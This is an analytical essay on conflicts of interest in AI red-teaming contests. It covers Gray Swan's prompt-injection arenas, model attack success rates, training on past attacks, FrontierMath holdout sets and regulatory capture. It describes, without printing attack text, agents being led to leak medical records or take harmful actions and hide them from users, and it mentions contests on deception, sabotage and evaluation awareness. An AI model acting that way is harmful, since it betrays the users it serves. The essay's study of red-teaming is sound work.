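Governments have long had trouble finding judges who understand a technical field and have no stake in it. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea and appointed commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the proposals. By the 1760s there were two serious methods. The clockmaker John Harrison had built a watch that kept accurate time on a voyage, so sailors could compare the time at home with local time. Astronomers preferred to measure the Moon's position against the stars and look up the time at home in tables.

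The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who favoured the lunar method, helped to make the observations that the Board used to check Harrison's watch on a voyage to Barbados in 1763 and 1764. Harrison's side complained that he was an interested party. In 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the Board. The watch had easily met the required accuracy on the voyage, but the Board paid only half of the top reward at first and wanted proof that other people could make such watches. Maskelyne later tested the watch at Greenwich and reported that it wasn't reliable enough.

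In the popular version, best known from Dava Sobel's *Longitude* (1995), a jealous astronomer cheats a lone genius. Historians such as Rebekah Higgitt and Richard Dunn have corrected much of this. Maskelyne wasn't competing for the reward himself and was only one of many commissioners. The Board had given Harrison grants for his work since 1737, and he eventually received more than £20,000, including a payment from Parliament in 1773. Navigators used the two methods together for decades, so the success of one didn't make the other worthless.

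Maskelyne still had a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, because his professional reputation was tied to the lunar method. The law set a numerical standard for accuracy on the voyage, which left him and the other commissioners little discretion. It also required a method to be "practicable and useful", and most of the quarrel was about what that meant. The Board argued, fairly, that a single expensive watch was of little use to a whole navy. Harrison complained, also fairly, that the Board had explained what it wanted only after his watch had passed the test at sea.

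## Developers' own models as contestants

Gray Swan has run three contests on AI agents with money from developers whose own models were among the targets. Participants broke every model in the first two, so a developer's reputation depended on how its models compared with its rivals'.

### The UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

The 2025 challenge had a prize pool of $171,800, and its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one example, a participant got an AI assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, every model failed repeatedly on all the target behaviours.

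Half the prize money went to the participants who broke the most combinations of model and behaviour. Gray Swan gave no extra points for breaking the same combination twice, so participants who had finished with the weak models had to try the resistant ones to earn more. It also paid $10,000 for examples of models refusing harmless requests. This was sensible because a developer can lower its attack success rate by making a model refuse almost everything.

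The rates ranged from about 1.5% for the best Claude model to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The best model from a company other than Anthropic was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 2.41%. Mistral's Pixtral Large (6.23%) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (5.89%) were the next weakest, according to Gray Swan.

Two sponsors had models near the top, while the three weakest models came from companies not named as sponsors. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary differences between models. All three of these weaker models had open weights, and open-weight models also tended to do worse in Gray Swan's next contest. Seven of the 22 models remain anonymous, so outsiders can't calculate complete averages for sponsors and non-sponsors.

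The timing of the sponsorships would allow a better test of whether sponsors got easier scenarios. *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* names only one developer, OpenAI, as a co-sponsor at launch, when the prize pool was a little over $130,000. Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined later, while new scenarios were still coming out every week. If sponsoring helped, their models should have moved up the ranking after they joined. Gray Swan has the data to check this, but its published ranking covers the whole contest and doesn't show changes over time.

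The rates depended heavily on the mix of scenarios, since indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average of 12.7% for all attacks, almost twice the rate of the weakest model in the ranking. An average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it, so the 12.7% must have a different denominator from the rates in the ranking. It may leave out attempts that participants never submitted for judging.

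Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, a fixed test for later models. Most of the 19 models it tested failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attacks. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't train their models to pass it. But it gave the sponsoring developers all the attacks from the contest, including those in the benchmark. A later model from OpenAI may therefore have an advantage on this benchmark over one from Mistral.

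### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In Gray Swan's next contest, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario had an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the participant could insert text, and a harmful action the participant had to get the agent to take. Participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

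An attack usually had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's reply to the user, mainly on whether the reply hid that action. The second test affected the size of the gaps between models. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the second test, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed the second test, and its overall rate implies that about 2% of all attempts produced the action.

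Gemini's attack success rate was 17 times Claude's under Gray Swan's rules, which generally required an attack to cause a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Without the concealment test, Gemini's rate would have been about 8 times Claude's, so Claude would still have beaten it comfortably. These figures are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two tests. Requiring concealment is reasonable, since a user who notices an attack can often limit the damage. Anthropic proposed the contest, but there is no evidence that it asked for this rule.

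### What anonymous names can and can't prevent

Gray Swan gave the models random names that differed for each participant. It listed them alphabetically and selected the first one by default, so the default model was random. This prevented participants from going easy on a company they liked or concentrating on one they disliked. This naming system was probably better than the earlier contest's, where each model seems to have had a single code name. Participants there could have told one another that "Capella" (Llama 3.3 70B) was easy to break.

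The safeguard seems to have worked, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with a model's attack success rate. Participants could still choose which models to spend their time on, and they made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. The 50 most active people did about 88% of the work, so a few people's habits could have affected the results.

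To see whether attacks that worked on one model would also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, except for the computer scenarios that some models couldn't handle. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, while Alibaba's Qwen3 VL was the weakest, with 53%. The models faced nearly the same attacks, so it is unlikely that Claude did well only because participants had neglected it. However, the test somewhat favours resistant models, since most of the attacks had first succeeded against weaker ones.

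Giving models random names can't correct for a biased choice of scenarios. A developer that helps write scenarios may suggest tasks like those its model was trained on, even without intending to cheat, because its engineers will naturally think of problems they have already worked on. Participants would then find the model resistant whatever name it was given.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened with the coding scenarios, though they don't single out a company. They based these scenarios on real records of coding agents at work, and attacks succeeded only 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% in the tool scenarios. One possible reason they give is that the records resembled data from the models' safety training. If most of the records came from one company's coding agent, that company's models might have had an extra advantage, but the paper doesn't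 name the agents.

The choice of scenarios could make the same model look very weak or fairly safe. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes another contest, in which all the teams used the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. In a baseline test with 50 attacks per scenario, the attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in 7 of the 21 scenarios and less than 20% of the time in 9 others.

The attack format can also change how models rank. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. In longer conversations, the rates were 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Claude. Cisco sells security products, so it has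 an interest in showing that models need protection, but no obvious interest in which model ranks first. The Arena allowed participants only one turn. A developer that knew its model was weak in long conversations would have had reason to prefer that format.

Random names also don't make the models' settings equal. Gray Swan turned off extended reasoning for most models but couldn't for all of them. It added GPT-5.1 only for the last wave. Three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the computer scenarios, which were the ones where Gemini did worst. None of these differences obviously favoured anyone, but an organiser could use settings like these to help a sponsor.

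### Did the designers' models do better?

Dziemian and colleagues write that they designed the scenarios with UK AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Staff of all these developers except Amazon are co-authors. The comparison below uses this list of developers, although the paper's statement of contributions doesn't mention Amazon and is unclear about OpenAI's role.

Eight of the 13 models came from the four companies on that list. The rates in the paper's chart average about 2.9% for these eight models and about 5.2% for the other five. This gap may not mean that designing scenarios helped, because the three Claude models, at 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, lower the first average, and Gemini, at 8.5%, raises the second.

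| Models | Number | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All models from the four named designers | 8 | about 2.9% |
| The same, without Anthropic's | 5 | about 4.1% |
| All models from other companies | 5 | about 5.2% |
| The same, without Google's | 4 | about 4.4% |

Most of the difference comes from two companies. This doesn't prove that the designers had no advantage, because removing the best company from one side and the worst from the other will always narrow a gap. If OpenAI didn't help with the scenarios, its two models belong in the other group, and moving them would also narrow the gap because both had low rates.

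Amazon's and Meta's results suggest that developers did not gain a large advantage from helping to design the scenarios. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was nearly as weak as Qwen when Gray Swan reran the attacks, at 51%. Meta's SecAlign-70B was also one of the weaker models, even though Meta had trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Both might have done even worse in scenarios written by someone else.

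A company that takes prompt injection seriously is likely to spend more on training against it, and is also more likely to offer help with a contest on it. Its models would then do better than average even if its advice had no effect on the scenarios. The averages can't show whether the cause is this, influence over the scenarios, or greater skill. Models from the same company also tend to have similar weaknesses, so the comparison is effectively between four companies and five others, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

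Google was not a named designer, but its next model still improved. When Gray Swan reran the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better training could therefore explain differences as large as the one between the two groups.

A contest could measure the designers' advantage if the organiser recorded who wrote each scenario. For each company, it would calculate:

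advantage = (rivals' rate − company's rate, on the company's own scenarios) − (rivals' rate − company's rate, on everyone else's scenarios)

Suppose a company's model has a rate of 2% on other people's scenarios and 1% on the company's own, while its rivals average 5% on both. Its lead grows from 3 to 4 percentage points, so the advantage from the company's own scenarios is 1 point. Skill and investment should help the model on both sets, so they mostly cancel out. The company might have written scenarios on a topic it is unusually good at, but that is part of the advantage the organiser wants to detect. Gray Swan has published the Arena's scenarios, so outsiders could do most of this work if they knew who suggested each one.

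Tests from other organisations are a weaker check. In *LivePI*, another benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time across five models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the most resistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the least. Anthropic and Google were also at the top and bottom of the Arena, which suggests that the Arena's design didn't create the difference between them. OpenAI did much worse on *LivePI* than in the Arena. Its GPT-5.3-Codex had an attack success rate of 27.2% on *LivePI*, compared with 16.6% for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, while in the Arena its models were close to Claude and ahead of an earlier Kimi. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so these results don't show that the Arena favoured OpenAI.

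### Training on the last round's attacks

Gray Swan's partners received attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and Dziemian writes that they could use these attacks to train defences. Such training can raise a model's next contest score more than its resistance to new attacks, because participants reuse attacks that worked before. In the Arena, one template with small changes succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

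A model's rate in the next round is approximately:

next rate = (share of familiar attacks × their success rate) + (share of new attacks × their success rate)

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time against both familiar and new attacks. After training, it fails 1% of the time against familiar attacks and 4.5% against new ones. If 60% of the attempts in the next round are familiar, its overall failure rate will be 2.4%. That rate has fallen by more than half, but the rate against new attacks has fallen by only a tenth. New scenarios reduce this problem without removing it, since participants can adapt old attacks to them.

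Neither Gray Swan nor its partners appear to have published a test of this with contest data. The closest experiment used attacks found by automated tools. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). They then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, these succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on more attacks and on 11 against the other.

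The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers blame this at least partly on the tools, which kept rewording a few tricks, so extra examples taught the model little. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones on which the original model was known to be weak. Contest data may be more varied because hundreds of people contribute to it. But the Arena's participants also repeated themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks, four of which each came from a single person.

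The same researchers developed their own defence, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Standard attacks on a public benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the models they trained this way. Attackers that could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The tasks differ, so these figures don't measure the gap exactly, but a very low score against known attacks didn't mean the models could resist a persistent attacker.

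OpenAI built its own copy of the Arena to test GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The low rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in the contest therefore depended partly on the limits of the people attacking it.

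OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its products since GPT-5.3. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct attacks, the model had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier.

The improvement on an outside benchmark was much smaller. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers given up to 15 attempts at an indirect attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. This is what one would expect if OpenAI's training had helped mostly with attacks like its own. However, OpenAI's largest reported gains were on direct attacks, and GPT-5.5 had probably already benefited from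 GPT-Red. OpenAI also reported that its defences succeeded over 97% of the time on several benchmarks of indirect attacks.

On the same outside benchmark, Anthropic's rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) says the benchmark is Gray Swan's and has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If some of these attacks resemble the ones Anthropic received after the Arena, familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Familiarity is unlikely to explain Anthropic's whole lead, because OpenAI was also a partner in the Arena and its score hardly changed. These rates are measured over 15 attempts, so they aren't comparable with the Arena's per-attempt rates.

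An organiser can test for this problem by keeping some scenarios secret. The competition in *Adaptive Adversaries* gave teams ten scenarios to practise on and scored them on 21 others. A defence that did well on the first set and badly on the second would have learned the practice scenarios instead of a general skill. Gray Swan could run a similar test by withholding a random part of each round's attacks from every developer, then comparing how new models do on the attacks their developers received and the ones they didn't. Dziemian writes that Gray Swan does withhold some attacks. But the attacks each developer doesn't receive are mainly those on its rivals' closed models, which aren't a random sample.

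### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark raised similar questions outside AI safety. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

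Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu responded to the criticism in January 2025. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be able to tell the contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and, according to Besiroglu, had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was also preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A holdout set lets an evaluator compare a model's scores on problems its developer has and hasn't seen. The set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's result, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's figure and its promise.

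In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was different from the announced one, OpenAI had probably given the announced model more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

Better evidence came later, from a harder tier for which Epoch kept back the solutions to 20 of the 48 private problems. In early 2026, Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of these 20 problems but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. Training on the solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. The holdout set therefore helped clear OpenAI of a suspicion that its earlier secrecy had encouraged, although it couldn't show whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems a year before.

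OpenAI had more direct access to the FrontierMath problems than any developer is known to have had in Gray Swan's contests. Anthropic and Meta helped with the Arena's design, but participants wrote the attacks during the contest, so no developer could have trained on them beforehand. The risk of prior access is greater with benchmarks made from old attacks, because developers may already have some of those attacks.

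### Indirect Prompt Injection Black

Gray Swan's third contest began on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn calls it the company's largest so far. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. It doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

The score may depend on fewer people than before. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Those who remain are more likely to have taken part in earlier rounds and to reuse attacks that worked in them. That would help developers that had already trained their models on those attacks.

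On December 1, Gray Swan (2026) launched a separate public ranking, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. This should make the ranking less dependent on sponsors than a contest. But Gray Swan also uses its contests to find new attacks and develop benchmarks, and it still tests models privately for developers. It made 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which develops its own models.

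Reflection AI helped pay for the prizes in Indirect Prompt Injection Black, as Anthropic did, but it isn't among the developers named as partners in the earlier contests. If Gray Swan ranks the models, a poor result for Reflection AI's Beam model would suggest that sponsorship alone isn't enough to get a good score, but a good result would be harder to interpret, since Reflection AI could have trained Beam well without anyone's help.

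## Capture of the contest agenda

A developer can benefit from a contest about a problem it already wanted to solve, even if nobody favours its model. The judges may be fair and the scores accurate, while nobody examines the harms the developer would rather not discuss. Critics sometimes call this capture, a term from the study of government regulators.

### What counts as capture

Two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who claims capture should therefore show three things:

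- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to dispute
- that policy has moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused a good part of the move

The same test works for contests, with the choice of subjects in place of regulation. Intent matters because almost every decision benefits someone, and those who benefit nearly always had a motive. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

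Developers capture the contest agenda only if their proposals repeatedly displace subjects that matter more to the public, and if they intend this. Anthropic influenced the agenda when it proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but influence alone isn't capture. Nor is it capture if an organiser and a developer independently conclude that prompt injection is urgent.

Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should. A contest that finds real flaws in AI agents but neglects other harms would be at most weakly captured, and cancelling it would leave the public worse off. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases, but think people currently claim capture far too easily.

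The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that it could be found in the laws a legislature has passed. No law lists the subjects that safety contests should cover, so the nearest equivalent may be governments' stated priorities. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A contest that ignores bias is consistent with the public interest by that measure, but may not be if the measure is how much harm people suffer.

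### The argument that developers shift the agenda

The case for capture usually rests on an argument like this:

1. Contests direct researchers' attention to particular problems.
2. Developers decide which contests get money and access to models.
3. Developers prefer problems whose solutions help their products, or at least don't threaten them.
4. Research therefore drifts towards the problems that developers prefer.

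Even if all of this is true, it shows only that research has drifted away from some problems. To establish capture, one would also have to show that the neglected problems matter more to the public and that developers meant to steer research away from them.

The UK AISI challenge drew nearly 2,000 people and led to a benchmark, so a contest's subject can affect research long after the prizes are awarded. But a contest diverts research only if it draws people away from other work. Many participants are hobbyists who might otherwise have done no safety research, and nobody seems to have measured how many entrants switched topics.

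Company funding is associated with more attention in AI research more broadly. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 conference papers. In their comparison, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. This may be because companies fund researchers who are already successful. The paper also treats a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is only about 1.8%.

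Governments and philanthropists have also paid for contests, so developers don't control all the money. Developers have more control over access to models, but only closed ones, which many people use.

### What sponsors choose to study

Health research offers the most evidence that sponsors prefer research questions that suit them. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a review of 36 studies led by the university's Alice Fabbri. Nineteen of the studies found that companies tended to fund research on things they could sell. Food companies, for example, typically funded studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than studies of whole diets.

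Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents showed companies planning research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. Carpenter and Moss ask for this kind of evidence of intent.

A sponsor can also shift attention without funding any false research. In one analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise affects health, so the individual studies may have been good, but together they drew attention away from the sponsors' products.

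Other results are less clear. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other studies of nutrition and obesity. Fabbri and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference, because only about ten of their 121 studies disclosed food-industry money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier work disagrees on whether ties to industry skew academic agendas. Much of that work relied on asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced them.

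*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities by searching titles and abstracts for words associated with particular risks. The table gives the counts as shares of each group's papers.

| Subject | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
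| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion and addictive features | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The companies gave relatively more attention to errors that annoy their customers, and less to misinformation, which often harms other people. This fits the premise that developers prefer problems whose solutions help their products. However, the companies' share for misinformation is based on only about eight papers, and a keyword search will miss some relevant work.

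The universities weren't very different overall. High-risk uses and harms after release made up 6% of their papers and 4% of the companies', and Strauss and colleagues found no paper in either group on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. They blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. A researcher who chooses subjects out of a sincere belief in that view hasn't captured the agenda, even if the choice suits an employer.

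They also observe that when AI companies disclose risks, they concentrate on people who misuse their models and say little about harm from ordinary commercial use. This resembles the food industry's interest in exercise. A company can blame an outside attacker for a jailbreak or prompt injection, but it has no one else to blame when a chatbot it designed encourages a lonely user to keep talking.

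Studies of who funds whom are weaker evidence about whether funding affects what researchers study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from large technology companies. The share was also 58% among all the AI professors with known funding, so the figure doesn't show that the companies were targeting their critics.

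Abdalla and Abdalla's most quoted figure comes from a count of 17 opinion pieces in Nature and Science, 10 of which had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) describes the result more broadly, as 59% of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects. Abdalla and Abdalla also say they can't prove the companies intended to influence academics. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, but no comparable records existed for technology companies.

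Gnewuch and Ruas roughly compared the subjects of papers by funding source. The same four academic fields received the most citations regardless of funding. The ten most cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. These fields are too broad to settle whether subjects differ with funding, since research on prompt injection and research on biased chatbots would both usually count as computer science.

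### Weedon's criticism of OpenAI's contest

Two days after OpenAI opened its gpt-oss-20b challenge, Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, criticised its choice of subjects. OpenAI wanted new kinds of technical failure and put less emphasis on harms that online safety workers often raise, such as sexual images of children, misinformation, and attachments to chatbots that end in tragedy. She also worried that the search for clever new attacks could distract from known weaknesses, such as models working less well in some languages.

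Weedon asked who decides what counts as evidence. In this contest, OpenAI largely decided. She called the contest "meaningful progress" and didn't accuse OpenAI of capture, but she worried that such exercises might become rituals that make a company look accountable while the harder problems remain.

The best argument against the view that OpenAI chose harmless questions is that its topics could have embarrassed it badly. They included deception, sabotage and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a participant had shown that gpt-oss-20b behaved well only when it recognised a test, this would have cast doubt on OpenAI's own safety results.

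There were also practical reasons to leave some subjects out. Inviting the public to generate sexual images of children would be illegal in most countries. Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot can take months to develop, and participants had three weeks. A prize for new flaws makes sense if the company is already dealing with the old ones, though Weedon pointed out that it wasn't clear whether OpenAI was. The omission of misinformation is harder to explain on practical grounds, because hackers had already competed to produce it at DEF CON in 2023.

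A sceptic could answer that a finding can embarrass OpenAI without threatening its business. Reports of a deceptive model interest researchers and can even make the model sound impressive, while reports of harm to users can lead to lawsuits. On August 26, 2025, the day submissions closed, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That suit can't explain OpenAI's choice of subjects, which came earlier. But chatbot companies already faced similar suits, and OpenAI would have known that this kind of harm carried legal risk.

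None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. Weedon gives a reasonable account of the public interest, but a single contest can't show a lasting shift, and there is no public evidence of why OpenAI left these harms out.

### The subjects of 13 contests

Comparing contests could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single case. The table includes the five contests compared at the start, Anthropic's public test of its classifiers, Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, and six other well-known contests from 2023 to 2026 whose subject and main backers are public.

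| Contest | Year | Main subject | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No developer money in the prizes** | | | |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2023 | Models that resist shutdown or learn the wrong goal | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–2025 | Finding and patching software flaws | DARPA and ARPA-H |
| AI bias bounty | 2024 | Bias in chatbots | US defence department |
| SafeBench | 2024–2025 | New safety benchmarks | Schmidt Sciences |
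| **Some or all prizes from developers** | | | |
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Prompt injection | OpenAI and other AI companies |
| Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON | 2023 | Misinformation, bias, privacy and security | Nvidia gave prizes; eight AI companies lent models |
| LLMail-Inject | 2024–2025 | Prompt injection through email | Microsoft |
| Test of Constitutional Classifiers | 2025 | Jailbreaks on chemical weapons | Anthropic |
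| Nova AI Challenge | 2025 | Safety of coding assistants | Amazon |
| UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | 2025 | Prompt injection and other attacks on agents | UK AISI and several developers |
| gpt-oss-20b challenge | 2025 | Deception, sabotage and similar failures | OpenAI |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Results in 2026 | Indirect prompt injection | UK AISI and several developers |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Black | 2026 | Indirect prompt injection | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI |

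Five of the nine contests with developers' money were mainly about prompt injection, and none of the other four was. If sponsors and subjects were unrelated, the chance that all five would fall among those nine is the number of ways to choose five contests from nine, divided by the number of ways to choose five from 13:

126 ÷ 1,287 ≈ 10%

The pattern could easily be a coincidence. The 10% figure makes it look stronger than it is, because Gray Swan organised three of the five contests, which were therefore not independent choices. The sample also isn't random. It leaves out many smaller contests, and it includes contests without developers' money to allow a comparison, so it can't be used to estimate how common those are. The sample is useful for finding possible explanations and counterexamples, but not for estimating how much sponsors affect contest subjects.

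SafeBench is one counterexample. The Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of models, and entrants could choose subjects within four broad areas. One of the top prizes went to AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents. Academic researchers chose that subject, and a nonprofit awarded the prize without money from a developer.

SafeBench still had some ties to the industry. Schmidt Sciences was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and an early investor in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic. Only the two government-funded contests, one of which was about bias, had no such ties.

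The DEF CON contest is another kind of counterexample, because developers lent their models to people trying to elicit bias and political misinformation. The White House had backed the event, which may have made it awkward for developers to refuse. None of the later contests in the table that took developers' money was mainly about bias or misinformation. This might be the start of the shift needed to support a claim of capture, but one event in 2023 is a poor baseline, and HackAPrompt was already about prompt injection that year.

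No contest in the table focused mainly on addiction or deskilling (the loss of skills that people stop practising). *Brainrot* (2026) argues that both are overlooked risks of AI and draws a parallel with regulatory capture. But the four contests that developers didn't fund left them out too, so the omission isn't good evidence against developers in particular.

### Other explanations

Some harms are much easier to score than others. A program can check whether an agent has sent a file to an attacker, but to measure addiction, an organiser would have to get people's consent and follow them for months. This probably explains why no one has run a contest on addiction, with or without funding from AI developers.

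Ease of scoring doesn't explain every gap. An organiser could fairly easily score whether a model reproduces a copyrighted book by comparing its answers with the text, or score differences between languages by asking the same questions in each. Copyright is also a serious legal problem for developers, so if they were avoiding subjects that threaten them, one would expect no contest on it. But none of the contests without their money was about copyright either.

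Prompt injection is also a danger to users. CAISI found that, compared with agents based on leading American models, agents based on DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. Customers want such flaws fixed, and so do developers, because customers won't trust an agent that has them. When these interests coincide, a contest can serve both the developer and the public.

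Public institutes also chose the subject. CAISI calls agent hijacking a key area of its work and had published on how to test for it about a year before the Arena's results came out. This is evidence against capture, but it isn't fully independent, because CAISI and UK AISI worked with developers on the Arena and rely on them for access to models. The institutes also follow their governments' priorities. Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it dropped bias from its institute's remit, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change.

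The organiser's own speciality may influence the choice of subjects more than its sponsors do. Gray Swan sells security and its staff know how to run contests on attacks, so it would probably have chosen similar subjects whoever paid.

Organisers' records of which subjects they proposed and which ones sponsors turned down could separate these explanations. If developers had repeatedly refused cheap, easily scored contests on copyright or misinformation while paying for ones on prompt injection, difficulty of scoring would be a poor explanation. Messages that cited legal risk or bad publicity as the reason for refusing would be evidence of intent. If organisers had never proposed such contests, the developers could hardly have blocked them.

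A funder with no stake in a developer could also test the claim directly by offering prize money for a contest on any subject. The contest would use open-weight models, so it would not need any developer's consent. If organisers then proposed a much wider range of subjects, developers' money or control of access would be a likely cause of the present narrow range. If organisers still mostly proposed prompt injection, a critic could reply that they had absorbed the developers' way of thinking. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, and they require the same proof that it harms the public and that the companies set out to cause it.

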